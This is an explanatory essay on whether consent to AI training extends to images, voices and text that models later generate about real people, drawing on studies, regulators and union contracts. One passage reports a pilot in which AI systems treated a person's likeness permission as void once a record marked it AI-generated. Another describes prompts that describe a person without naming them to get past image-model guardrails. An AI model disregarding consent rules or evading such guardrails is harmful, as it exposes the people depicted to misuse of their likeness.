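# Does Consent to AI Training Cover What the Model Generates About You?

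## Training, generation and the three cases used here

Generative AI models produce new text, images, sound or video on request. Companies build them from very large collections of existing material, much of which concerns real people: photographs of them, recordings of their voices, what they have written and what others have written about them. The finished models can then produce new pictures and voices of identifiable people, and new statements about them. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that public debate about consent has concentrated on how the models are built, and above all on copyright and ways of opting out. Whether a permission or refusal given at that stage has any bearing on what a model later produces about a person is a separate question, and the law on it is much less settled.

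### What happens in training, and what happens afterwards

A generative model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the model's output is nonsense. The developer gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired result, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. For many image models, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains the model to predict that noise, so that it can later start from pure noise and a caption and produce a new picture. This account follows the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, told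 the Office that they had trained it on two billion pairs of images and captions.

Most of this material comes from scraping, in which automated programs copy public web pages. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), scraped pages supplied more than 99 per cent of the data for the first and largest stage of training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models behind ChatGPT, and licensed collections supplied the rest. A licence is a contract with whoever holds the rights in the material, who may not be the person who appears in it. The picture agency Getty Images told the U.S. Copyright Office that, when it licenses works for a commercial image model, it selects content whose copyright, publicity and privacy rights have already been cleared for commercial use. Without that step, a licence secures the photographer's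 agreement but not the sitter's. Training inclusion, the use of a person's image, voice or information in a model's training data, can therefore happen with her agreement, somebody else's or nobody's.

Generation happens when someone uses the finished model. The user types a request and may attach a file. The system around the model may add hidden instructions or block the request. If the request goes through, the model computes an output, which can be text, an image, audio or video. This does not change the weights, and the system does not go back to the training data. But many chatbots run a web search and pass the results to the model with the request, so an answer about a person may come from the weights, a web page, something the user typed, or a mixture that the user cannot separate.

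The people who train a model are often not the people who generate with it. Meta trained its Llama 3 models and published the weights. Perplexity and Nvidia then trained them further and released their own models, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office, users downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in a month. The Office warns that speaking loosely of a model's "training" can obscure which data a developer used, for what purpose, and who the developer was. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) describes a chain for images that runs from the people who assemble data, through model developers, companies that offer the model as a service and third parties who retrain it, to users, sites for sharing models and the social media platforms that carry the results. A person who gave or refused permission to the company at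 the start of such a chain has usually never dealt with anyone at the end of it. Generation may also happen years after training, since a photograph scraped once can influence outputs for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights.

Training and generation also affect different people. Two billion training pictures contain a vast number of faces, but most of those people will never appear in an output. Bariach and colleagues note that models trained on diverse pictures of many people often yield average or indistinct faces, and can depict a particular person recognisably only after training on enough pictures of that person. Conversely, a person can appear in an output although no developer ever trained on a picture of her, because a user can attach a photograph of her, known as a reference image, and ask the model to alter it.

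The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection regulators of the EU's member states, makes a similar division. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) distinguishes a development phase, which runs from writing code and collecting data to the end of training, from a deployment phase, which covers the model's use. The division is least clear when a developer trains a model specifically to imitate one person. The EDPB gives the example of a model trained further, or fine-tuned, on a small set of an individual's voice recordings to mimic that voice. Someone who agrees to that has plainly agreed to some imitation, and the argument will be over which imitations. Agreeing to the training of a general-purpose model implies far less, because the same model might draw a cathedral, a cartoon dog or the person who agreed.

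### Who has a say over a picture

Suppose a friend photographs a woman on a beach, and she posts the picture on a photo-sharing site. At least four parties have some interest in what an AI developer or user does with it.

The woman's interest is in her likeness, the features by which other people recognise her, chiefly her face, body, voice and name. The friend's interest is copyright, which usually belongs to whoever took the picture. People often confuse the two. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) explains that copyright covers the photograph or recording but not the identity of the person in it. A US appeals court wrote that "a voice is not copyrightable" in the singer Bette Midler's suit against Ford over an imitation of her voice.

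The friend can therefore license the photograph for AI training without asking the woman, which removes any copyright objection. An output that sets her face in an entirely new scene may copy nothing protected in the photograph. In that case the friend has no complaint, although the woman may have a serious one. If she had taken the picture herself, she would hold both the copyright and the interest in her likeness, but licensing the copyright would not automatically dispose of her likeness.

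The site that hosts the picture often has the most practical control over scraping, though it owns neither the face nor the photograph. Its operator writes the robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that automated crawlers should leave alone. Hutiri and colleagues point out that rights holders cannot always influence that file, and that a redirect from one page to another can erase a preference already stated. The woman may object to AI training while the site's operator allows it, or the other way round.

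The fourth party is the user, who decides what to ask for, what to attach and whether to publish the result. Users have interests worth protecting, for instance in parody or in retouching family pictures. Sometimes the user and the person depicted want the same thing. The country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke, used generative AI to release his first new song in more than a decade. The decision to publish matters because, as Bariach and colleagues argue, a misleading picture of a politician may do no harm while it stays on the user's computer and great harm once it circulates, although some sexual images wrong the person depicted as soon as someone makes them.

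Many works involve more than four people. Hutiri and colleagues, for example, describe a music track in which several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and an artist sampled from another recording may all hold rights.

Copyright protects the photographer, while data protection law and laws on likeness protect the person depicted. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to handle personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, only on one of six legal bases, one of which is consent. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), generally requires a business to get a person's consent before it collects, uses or discloses information about her. In most US states, the right of publicity lets people control certain uses, mainly commercial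 ones, of their name, image or voice. The GDPR and PIPEDA apply to the handling of information at any stage, whereas the right of publicity applies to the use of a person's identity, regardless of the data behind it.

### Does permission at training cover outputs, and should it?

Under existing law, if a person agreed to training, does her agreement make later outputs about her lawful? If she refused or was never asked, does that make them unlawful? The two questions need not have the same answer. A legal system could hold that training without permission makes a model's later use unlawful, and also that permission to train does not make any particular output lawful. It could also judge each output on its own merits and ignore the training. In their investigation of OpenAI, the Canadian regulators considered consent to the collection and use of data for training, and then considered separately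 whether OpenAI had consent to disclose personal information in ChatGPT's answers.

In *Emerging AI governance considerations in creative industries*, Fine, a privacy lawyer at the broadcaster SiriusXM, argues that existing privacy rules fit generative AI awkwardly. Most of them assume that an organisation first captures something, such as a voiceprint, and then handles it within set limits, while a generative model makes a new voice that nobody recorded. Fine writes that the question begins to shift from whether data was processed lawfully to whether anyone properly authorised the synthetic likeness.

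Whether permission to train *should* also cover what the model generates depends on what is fair and what consent is for. There is a reasonable case that it should, at least where a person signed a contract. She knew she was helping to build a machine that generates things, the developer paid her on that basis, and a business cannot easily plan around a permission it must seek again for every picture. But she could not have foreseen everything the model might generate. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can consent to the first use of their data but cannot meaningfully consent to the countless outputs it may make possible. Their example is a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system on the understanding that it will narrate audiobooks. The same model could imitate the actor delivering hate speech, endorsing a candidate or giving financial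 advice. The example is persuasive against treating permission to train as permission for everything, but weaker against the narrower claim that the actor agreed to audiobooks and similar uses.

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI point out that permission at training is all or nothing, so refusing it also deprives a person of uses she might have welcomed or wanted to sell. They would keep consent to training as one control and add others at generation and distribution. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) takes a similar position for people who have already licensed their likeness. It also reports a small pilot in which AI systems reliably followed a stated licence rule, but in some runs, when a record marked a real person's likeness as AI-generated, they treated her permission as no longer necessary. This is a mistake because a person still has an interest in a synthetic picture that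 depicts her.

### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented. Assume in each that the law under discussion applies, wherever the people and companies happen to be.

**Case 1: the actor.** An actor signs a release that lets a company train a model on recordings of her. Later, one of the company's customers, whom she has never met, uses the model to make an advertisement that uses her face and voice to recommend a product. The release contains no term about advertisements.

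Real performers have been in similar positions. Scott Jacqmein, an actor in Dallas, sold rights to his image for $750, and avatars made from it then promoted products on TikTok in several languages, according to the OECD's *Actor's Image Used Without Consent in AI-Generated TikTok Ads* (2025). ABS-CBN's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms... and regretted it* reports that the South Korean actor Simon Lee licensed his image and then saw himself presented as a surgeon or a gynaecologist in advertisements for dubious health cures. Both men had given some consent, as has the actor in the invented case. She disputes how far her consent extends, which may depend largely on the wording of the contract. In The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), the business lawyer Alyssa Malchiodi warns against terms that are "broad, perpetual and irrevocable". The invented release is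 narrower than that, which makes it hard to interpret.

**Case 2: the holiday photographs.** A private person puts her holiday photographs online. A developer scrapes them without her knowledge and trains an image model on them. Later a stranger uploads one of the photographs to an image tool built on that model and asks for a degrading edit.

The scraping and the edit may be unrelated wrongs. Bariach and colleagues explain that a tool that edits an uploaded picture does not need to have learned the person's appearance, because the reference image already contains it. To make a fake nude, for example, the model needs only to have learned from pictures of other people what bodies generally look like. Even if the developer had asked this woman's permission and respected a refusal, the stranger could have made the same edit. Her grievances about the scraping and the edit are against different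 parties, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. If a friend took the photograph, the friend may also have a copyright claim.

**Case 3: the false biography.** A user asks a chatbot about a man by name. The chatbot replies with a fluent but false biography that includes an offence he never committed.

Language models produce likely sequences of words, and a likely sentence about a person may be false. The Canadian regulators found that such models sometimes generate entirely fabricated statements, and that OpenAI had not assessed the general accuracy of what its models produced about individuals. This case involves no picture and therefore no photographer, so copyright is of little help. The man's name may well occur in the training data, perhaps on a staff page or in a local news item, but the case assumes that no document there connects him with the offence. Nobody could have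 withheld a document that did not exist, and his permission to train, had anyone sought it, could have covered only existing material.

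## How a model comes to depict a particular person

A recognisable person can appear in a generative model's output in several ways, some of which depend on the training data much more than others. The model may have learned her face from many captioned pictures, or it may reproduce one training picture almost exactly. A user may train the model further on photographs of her, attach a photograph to the request, or describe her without using her name. A chatbot's answer about her may draw on associations learned in training or on a web page it has just fetched.

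### Learning a face from captioned pictures

An image model learns to connect a name with a face when the name recurs in many of its training captions and the face recurs in the pictures beside them. Training gradually builds this connection because it reduces the model's errors. A user who later types the name gets images with that face. Bariach and colleagues contrast this with older deepfake software, which merged existing pictures of a person. A model that has learned a likeness can place it in scenes and styles that no photograph has shown.

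The caption matters as much as the picture. A photograph of a woman on a beach with the caption "Last evening of the holiday" may teach the model something about beaches and about faces in general, but it doesn't link her face to her name.

### The imitation threshold

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, set out to find how many pictures of a person a model needs before it can imitate her. Suppose a dataset holds *n* captioned pictures, of which *k* show a certain person. Call the model trained on it Mₖ, and let *p* be a request that mentions her. Let I equal 1 if the pictures that the model makes from *p* recognisably show her, and 0 if they do not. The imitation threshold T is the smallest *k* that gives a 1:

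T = min { k ∈ {1, …, n} : I(Mₖ(p)) = 1 }

Directly measuring how the number of pictures of a person affects a model's ability to depict them would mean training many models, each with a different number of pictures of that person. Even an efficient search over 100,000 pictures would cost an estimated $10 million for one person. Verma and colleagues instead compared many people within existing models. One celebrity has three pictures in the training data, another has 300 and another 90,000, so comparing them approximates the experiment without training new models.

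The researchers used three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.1, 1.5 and 2.1), whose training datasets are public, and compiled four sets of 400 names: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For the artists, they tested imitation of a style rather than a face. To count the pictures of a person, they searched the captions for the name, then used face recognition to discard pictures that did not show that person. On average, only 60 per cent of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person showed that person.

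The researchers then generated 1,000 images for each name, 200 from each of five prompts, such as a request for a close-up portrait. They compared the generated faces with the training pictures using face recognition software, which turns each face into a list of numbers so that the similarity of two faces can be scored. They ordered the 400 people from fewest training pictures to most and applied a standard statistical method for finding where the average of a series shifts. Among celebrities, the scores stayed near zero up to a certain number of pictures and then rose, and that number is the estimated threshold.

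In the 2024 version, the threshold for celebrities was 364 pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 and 527 in version 2.1. For politicians it was 234 in versions 1.1 and 1.5 and 369 in version 2.1. Across faces and art styles, the range was 200 to 600 images. The latest version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), adds a fourth, older model and widens the range to 200 to 700. For faces alone, it gives 371 to 626 pictures for celebrities and 284 to 449 for politicians. These figures are imprecise. For example, the estimate for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1 is 399, give or take 85.

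People's judgments broadly agreed with the software's. Fifteen participants rated 100 generated images of 40 celebrities, half of them above the threshold and half below. Their judgments of whether the imitation had succeeded matched the threshold's prediction 82.5 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of a general pattern, but there is still a substantial chance of error about any one person.

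### What the estimate assumes

Comparing different people, instead of retraining models on one person, requires three assumptions. Verma and colleagues tested each of them, with mixed force.

They assume that people within a set are interchangeable, so that if the model learned one celebrity from 300 pictures, it would have learned any other equally well from 300. To check this, they compared people whose picture counts differed by fewer than ten and found average differences in score very close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average could be near zero even if individual pairs differed widely. Some of the reported averages are negative, so differences in opposite directions must be cancelling out.

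The estimate also assumes that no hidden factor distorts the relation between the number of pictures and the quality of the imitation. This assumption has a much better test, which comes close to the experiment that the definition calls for. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten people, including the Argentine politician Javier Milei, who became prominent only after the model's release. They mixed between 50 and 800 pictures of these people with 10,000 random training pictures and trained the model further on the mixture for one pass. At 250 pictures, the average score reached the level typical of politicians above the threshold. The comparison method had estimated the threshold at 234 pictures for the same model.

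The average score in the test also rose gradually, from 0.07 with 50 pictures to 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.36 with 700. A model may already produce a partial resemblance of a person with 150 pictures, so being below the threshold does not necessarily make someone safe.

The method also treats every picture of a person as equally useful. When the researchers trained the model 20 times on different random selections of 400 pictures, the scores barely changed. But large random selections from one pool tend to resemble each other, and the study's own exceptions suggest that the kind of picture matters a great deal. Cacee Cobb has 706 pictures in the data, well above the threshold, yet the model imitates her poorly. Only six show her alone. Politicians have about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may be why their threshold is lower.

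Exceptions in the other direction mostly came from miscounting. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, but the model could imitate her because another 12,177 had captions with the spelling Thandie. The count also leaves out pictures whose captions do not name the person at all. In a random sample of 100,000 training pictures, face recognition matched 52 to Abraham Lincoln, and only one of those had a caption naming him. The other 51 are nearly all of the Lincoln pictures in the sample, though Verma and colleagues regard the omission as negligible because 51 is a tiny share of 100,000. The figure of several hundred is therefore best read as a count of pictures with captions naming the person, and it is a poor guide to how many pictures of that person a dataset holds.

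### What newer models do with a name

The study covers Stable Diffusion versions from 2022, and Verma and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to other models. The count is difficult to repeat on newer models because developers rarely disclose all their training data, so later research has looked at what models produce when a user types a name.

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) collected the names and photographs of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from the world-famous to the obscure. For each person they invented a similar name, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster. They then generated four pictures per name, real and invented, with each of four models from two more recent families, SDXL and Flux. When a model has learned a person's appearance, the four pictures tend to show the same face. When it has not, it generates plausible faces from cues in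 the name, such as apparent gender or ethnicity. These faces vary more and look like those it generates for other unfamiliar names.

All four models produced closer likenesses of more famous people, as measured by page views, but the correlations were only moderate (0.36 to 0.53). For the least famous tenth, a test based on the generated faces could hardly distinguish real names from invented ones. These people still have a Wikipedia page, so the models are presumably even less able to depict most private individuals by name. The study supports the broad pattern Verma and colleagues found but does not establish where the threshold now lies.

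Developers may also have deliberately weakened the link between names and faces. Flux is comparatively bad at depicting celebrities, and its users have speculated that the developer removed names from captions. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) reports that artists' names often had little or no effect on style in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training data. If a developer removes only the names, the faces remain in the training data, but users can no longer prompt for them by name.

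### Near-copies of single pictures

A model imitates a person when it produces a new picture in which they are recognisable. It can also memorise a training picture and reproduce it almost unchanged. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, researchers who tested Stable Diffusion found that about 2% of generated images closely resembled a picture in the training data. They suspected this was partly because some pictures occur in the data many times. Verma and colleagues likewise cite earlier research in which duplicates made memorisation more likely.

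The two-in-100 figure comes from an early model and is not a rate for pictures of people. But a model does not need hundreds of different photographs of someone to copy one of them. If a person is known for a single picture that has been reposted many times, a model could reproduce that picture even if it has far too few photographs of her to imitate her. The risk is much lower for an ordinary holiday photograph that appears once on one website.

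### Fine-tuning on one person

A user who wants pictures of someone the model cannot already depict can train it to generate that person's face. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The user can save these as a separate file and share it. Anyone who adds that file to the same model can then generate images of the person.

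In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. Many makers reported using as few as 20 photographs and consumer hardware. Among 2,083 models of real people based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, 96 per cent depicted women, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent.

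The tag is misleading because some of these people are not celebrities in the ordinary sense. More than 1,000 of the models carried tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Someone with so few followers is unlikely to have several hundred named pictures in a general training dataset, but a person can make a model of her without them.

Twenty photographs is far fewer than the 250 that Verma and colleagues needed in their own fine-tuning test. Their test was meant to copy the conditions of ordinary training, so it mixed each person's pictures with thousands of others and used each picture once. Fine-tuning for a single person focuses on her pictures and may use each one many times. The threshold therefore applies to what a general-purpose model picks up during training and does not limit what somebody can add afterwards.

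These files stay in circulation after one site removes them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar count of 33,804 Civitai models of real people, about 15 per cent of the files surveyed. Civitai later banned deepfakes of real people, and around 5,000 of the models then reportedly reappeared on Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models. Others remain on the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

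### A photograph supplied with the request

A reference image makes the extra training unnecessary. The tool processes the attached photograph along with the text request and carries the person's visible features into the output, whether the user wants a new scene or an edit to the photograph. One photograph is usually enough. According to *ComposeMe* (2025), most earlier research on generating particular people defined each person by a single image. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Training-Free Prompt, Image, and Guidance Enhancement* (2025) describes a video system that also uses a reference image to keep a person's face consistent, without training on that person.

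Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, measured how closely generated images resemble a particular person, using about 300 people. They gave the commercial models one clear photograph of the person, asked for a new scene, and scored the resulting face against several real photographs. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. For a rough comparison, Verma and colleagues used a similar score and treated two photographs as showing the same person if they scored above 0.46. *Beyond Facial Consistency* (2026) also found that GPT-Image-2 preserved identity best among the several commercial systems it compared.

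The likeness weakens with repeated editing. GPT-Image-2's face recognition score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four successive edits, and it was also lower when the face took up only a small part of the picture. These scores are an imperfect guide to likeness, because friends may notice differences that software misses.

Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells an alternative. Its system builds a profile of a person once, from several photographs, and can then use it with different image models. With the profile, GPT-Image-2's average rose from 0.64 to 0.78. The size of that improvement warrants caution because the company stands to gain from it. Its finding that competitors' models already produce a fair likeness from one photograph is more convincing, because the company had no reason to flatter them.

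This kind of profile is separate from both the model's weights and the user's request, and it keeps working when the company changes the underlying model. A person who had refused to let any image model train on her pictures would have no protection against someone else building a profile of her. Ren and colleagues accept that such systems should have the depicted person's consent and let her revoke it and have the profile deleted.

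### A description without a name

A model can also depict a real person when the request names no one. If it has learned to associate a face with a particular hairstyle, profession and style of dress, a description of those features may be enough to produce the face. The result is a likeness if other people can recognise the person, whether or not the user typed the name.

In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image models, partly with prompts that described a subject without naming it. For 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos, they had a language model write lists of visual keywords and descriptions of about 30 or 60 words. They discarded any text that contained the name or a known alias. Some of these prompts represent users trying to get round a block on names, and others represent users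 who don't know that the words describe something protected. In the test as a whole, every model produced recognisable protected content, and the commercial models refused requests at widely varying rates.

Earlier research that Hoag and colleagues cite showed that models reproduce recognisable fictional characters from descriptions alone. Real people are probably harder to reproduce this way, because thirty words can specify a superhero's costume far more exactly than a face. Descriptions also probably work only for people the model has already learned to depict. Given a careful description of someone who was not in its training data, a model will draw a person who fits the words, and any further resemblance will be due to chance.

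### Text about a person

Language models form associations with names in much the same way. When thousands of documents repeat the same facts about a politician, the model learns to produce those facts after her name. Verma and colleagues cite research showing that language models memorise a passage more easily the more often it occurs in the training data. A model may also learn how somebody writes, and Bariach and colleagues count imitating a person's writing style among the ways generative models reproduce identity.

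A name that occurs only a few times gives the model little information about the person. The model may then continue with whatever usually follows similar names and job titles, much like the invented faces that Alper and colleagues observed. An invented conviction is a statement about the man named, and a stranger cannot easily tell that it is false, whereas an invented face does not depict him, and people who know him will see that at once. If two people share a name, the model may also attach the better-documented person's history to the other.

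Live web search, like a reference image, gives a model information at the time of the request. A chatbot can therefore report something published that morning about a woman who appears nowhere in its training data. The same is true when a user pastes in a document about her. Keeping her information out of training has no effect on either kind of answer, although it may change what the chatbot produces when it does not search.

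### Who is in the data and who can be depicted

The table below lists separately whether the developer's original training data includes a person and whether a user can obtain a recognisable picture of that person. Its examples come from the Stable Diffusion models that Verma and colleagues studied, except for the woman whose photograph a stranger attaches.

| | A user can depict the person | A user cannot depict the person by name |
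|---|---|---|
| **In the training data** | Johnny Depp, with about 90,000 pictures: his name is enough | Cacee Cobb, with 706 pictures but only six of her alone: her name gives a poor likeness |
| **Not in the training data** | Javier Milei, after fine-tuning on several hundred pictures; or a private woman whose photograph a stranger attaches to a request | Javier Milei, in the original model before any fine-tuning |

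Being in the training data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being depicted. Milei's two entries show that a person can move from one column to the other without any change to the developer's data. Cobb could move as easily if somebody attached a photograph of her. The right-hand column covers only prompts that use a name, and a user can move almost anyone out of it by attaching a clear photograph found online.

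The link between training and output is strong for famous people whom users request by name or description, and for pictures that occur many times in the data. Even in these cases, one person's refusal may have little effect unless it covers nearly all the pictures. To reduce the number of named pictures of Depp to about 400, a developer would have to leave out more than 99 per cent of them. Most of those pictures probably belong to photographers, agencies and publishers.

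The link is strongest when somebody fine-tunes a model on a person's data in order to depict her. If the company in Case 1 trained its model specifically to reproduce the actor, its advertisement depends directly on the recordings she agreed to supply.

In Case 2, the link is weak because the model is very unlikely to have learned the woman's face from a few holiday photographs, which probably didn't have her name in the captions. In Case 3, leaving the man's pages out of the training data could even have made the chatbot's answer about him less accurate.

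## What consent to training can and cannot cover

What an agreement to training authorises depends on what the person knew, how free she was to refuse and whether she can change her mind.

### The conditions of valid consent

Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise wrong somebody. For example, a surgeon who operates without a patient's agreement may be assaulting her. Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at Hugging Face, trace the modern standard to medical ethics after the Second World War, which held that patients must be capable of deciding, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. Under the GDPR, consent to the use of personal data must similarly be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person may withdraw it at any time.

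A developer that scrapes a photograph without telling the person in it does not have her consent. Asking her would still leave the problem of what to tell her. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that even developers cannot predict particular outputs, that most people could not follow a technical explanation, and that the possible outputs are too many to list. The point about technical explanations is the weakest. Patients agree to anaesthesia without understanding how the drugs work, because what they need to know is what might happen to them. A developer could tell people much of this, such as whether the model is likely to produce recognisable pictures of them and whether strangers will be able to download the weights.

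An agreement to AI training can specify the company, the model and the material used, such as a set of recordings, yet be vague about what happens after training. It doesn't list the model's outputs, because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses.

Whether people can refuse depends on who is asking. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers. Almost all wanted companies to ask before training models on their work, but some employees doubted they could say no. One software engineer said "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". Actors face similar pressure over digital replicas, realistic computer-made imitations of a person's voice or appearance. According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, the American actors' union's guide to its 2023 film and television contract,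 a producer may refuse to hire an actor who will not agree to a replica. The contract does at least require producers to ask in advance, so the actor can decide whether the job is worth it.

Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet in training. A developer that deletes a recording from its files still has the weights that the recording helped shape, and retraining a large model without it is expensive. Withdrawal from future outputs is much easier, because a company that controls an actor's replica can stop making advertisements with it on the day she objects, whatever remains in the weights.

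### The scope, temporality and autonomy arguments

Pistilli and Trevelin give three arguments that consent to the use of data cannot extend to outputs, a shortfall they call the "consent gap".

The scope problem concerns what people can know about the use of their data. Some never learn that anyone is using it. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites without telling the people in them, and used them to build a face recognition tool that police forces adopted. Other people know about the use but cannot foresee its results. A voice actor's audiobook recordings, for example, could later be used to generate hate speech in that actor's voice. Companies may also infer things that nobody disclosed. The American retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products, and sent baby advertisements to a teenager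 before her father knew she was pregnant.

These examples involve different failures of consent. Clearview never asked for it, while the voice actor agreed to a specific use that did not include hate speech.

The temporality problem is that a person consents once, but their data continues to influence the model through its weights. Developers then train the model further, so the system that uses the data may differ greatly from the one the person heard about. Outputs posted online can also become training data for other models, and each time this happens, the connection to the original permission weakens.

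How much this matters depends on what persists. The lingering influence of a few holiday photographs does little to make a model more likely to depict the woman in Case 2, though she may still resent having contributed them. An actor whose recordings trained a replica of her voice is far more exposed. People may also change their minds because the technology has changed. A software engineer interviewed by Kyi and colleagues was fairly comfortable with training on his code while AI tools were weak, but said he would be much more reluctant once they could threaten his job prospects. Nobody had misled him, but stronger tools would change what his permission meant.

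The third argument, the autonomy trap, is that a choice a person makes freely can later reduce her control over her life. Borrowers who share their financial histories help to build systems that grade them, and those grades may keep them from getting a loan or a home. Someone who agrees to training may find synthetic versions of herself acting against her values.

This argument is the least convincing. A lease or an exclusive contract also narrows a person's later choices, and nobody thinks it void for that reason. The objectionable agreements are those that bind people indefinitely or in ways they could not foresee, so the problem is again one of time and scope. Refusing consent would also often fail to help, because a lender can score a borrower with an algorithm trained entirely on other people's histories.

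### Agreeing to uses that nobody can list yet

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a patient may give blood to a biobank, a store of samples for research, long before anyone designs the studies that will use it. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* distinguishes blanket consent, which allows unrestricted future uses, from broad consent, which allows future uses within limits on matters such as risk and oversight.

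*Ethics and biobanks* defends broad consent because people need only the information relevant to their choice. If many studies carry much the same risks and benefits, a general description may be enough. But a donor who agrees to biomedical research has not agreed to let the police or immigration authorities use her sample. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes broad consent as consent to governance, in which the donor trusts a committee to make decisions she would otherwise make study by study. Critics cited in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* object that this is merely a pragmatic way to get research done without telling people about the risks of studies nobody has yet conceived.

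Under this arrangement, an ethics board usually checks each new project against the limits of what participants agreed to, as Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) explain in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*. They still think a single consent becomes outdated. In their example, a healthy 25-year-old gives a sample and lets researchers see all her future health records. Years later, those records mention mental illness or domestic violence, and she has probably forgotten that she ever signed, so a right to withdraw is of little use to her. Rothstein and colleagues would limit access to future records to a period such as five years and then ask for consent again.

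People can therefore validly consent to a class of uses with similar risks without foreseeing each one, provided that somebody checks whether a new use belongs to the class. Audiobook narration is roughly such a class, although an actor might reasonably object to particular books. "Anything the model can generate" is too broad, because a novel read aloud and a fake political endorsement expose the actor to different harms. A developer could adapt broad consent by naming the permitted kinds of use, appointing someone independent to rule on doubtful ones and setting an end date. It could not realistically review every output the way an ethics board reviews every study, so the checks would have to apply to customers and types of use. Even these checks become impossible once a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can no longer refuse anyone access.

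Contracts for photographs and performances usually set narrower limits. A model release is a form in which the person in a photograph permits its use. According to PetaPixel's *Getty Images Launches First Model Release That Covers AI and Biometrics* (2022), Getty introduced a new form because existing releases did not cover AI or the facial data that software can extract from pictures. The stock-image company Freepik, in its *Legal Recommendations*, treats an ordinary release as permission to use the pictures from one session. Customers may remove the background or extend the edges of a picture, but they may not train an AI model on the person, because it could generate unlimited new pictures of her. Freepik considers it arguable to make her appear to say words she never said, whatever the form allows.

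The American actors' contract applies a similar idea to each use. A producer needs the actor's consent to create a replica and then, with limited exceptions, for each use, based on a "reasonably specific description". For a television series, the producer must identify each episode and describe what the replica will do in it. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) adds that a company that buys the replica must ask the actor for consent again.

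Union members have since ratified a new contract, which runs to 2030, with 91.4 per cent in favour, Screen Daily reported. One of its rules ties consent to what an actor could foresee. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers may digitally alter a performance without fresh consent as long as they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The new text specifies that the script must be one the actor had received by the day she performed the scene, so a producer cannot extend her consent by rewriting the script afterwards.

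By these standards, the actor in Case 1 has not agreed to the advertisement. Her release covers making a model, and a reasonable person would infer that the company meant to use the model for something. But recommending a product is a separate act that invites the public to rely on her judgement, and a training release that doesn't mention it is a poor basis for assuming she agreed.

### One consent or two

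A single agreement covering both training and later outputs would be the simplest arrangement, and it has some advantages. A person has the most bargaining power while the developer still needs her recordings, and she can then ask for a price that reflects later uses. Making one careful decision is also less tiring than making hundreds of small ones. Developers would have less reason to pay for licensed material if permission to train gave them no rights over outputs.

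In *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications*, Herbold, Valerius and colleagues (2024) consider a hypothetical woman, Alice, whose data a developer uses. They conclude that the GDPR usually presents no problem if Alice agreed specifically both to the training and to the later use of her data in a particular application. One form can cover both if it names both. They are much less comfortable with inferring consent to the later use from consent to the training. If a model has memorised personal data and could reveal it, they think each application that might reveal it probably needs its own consent.

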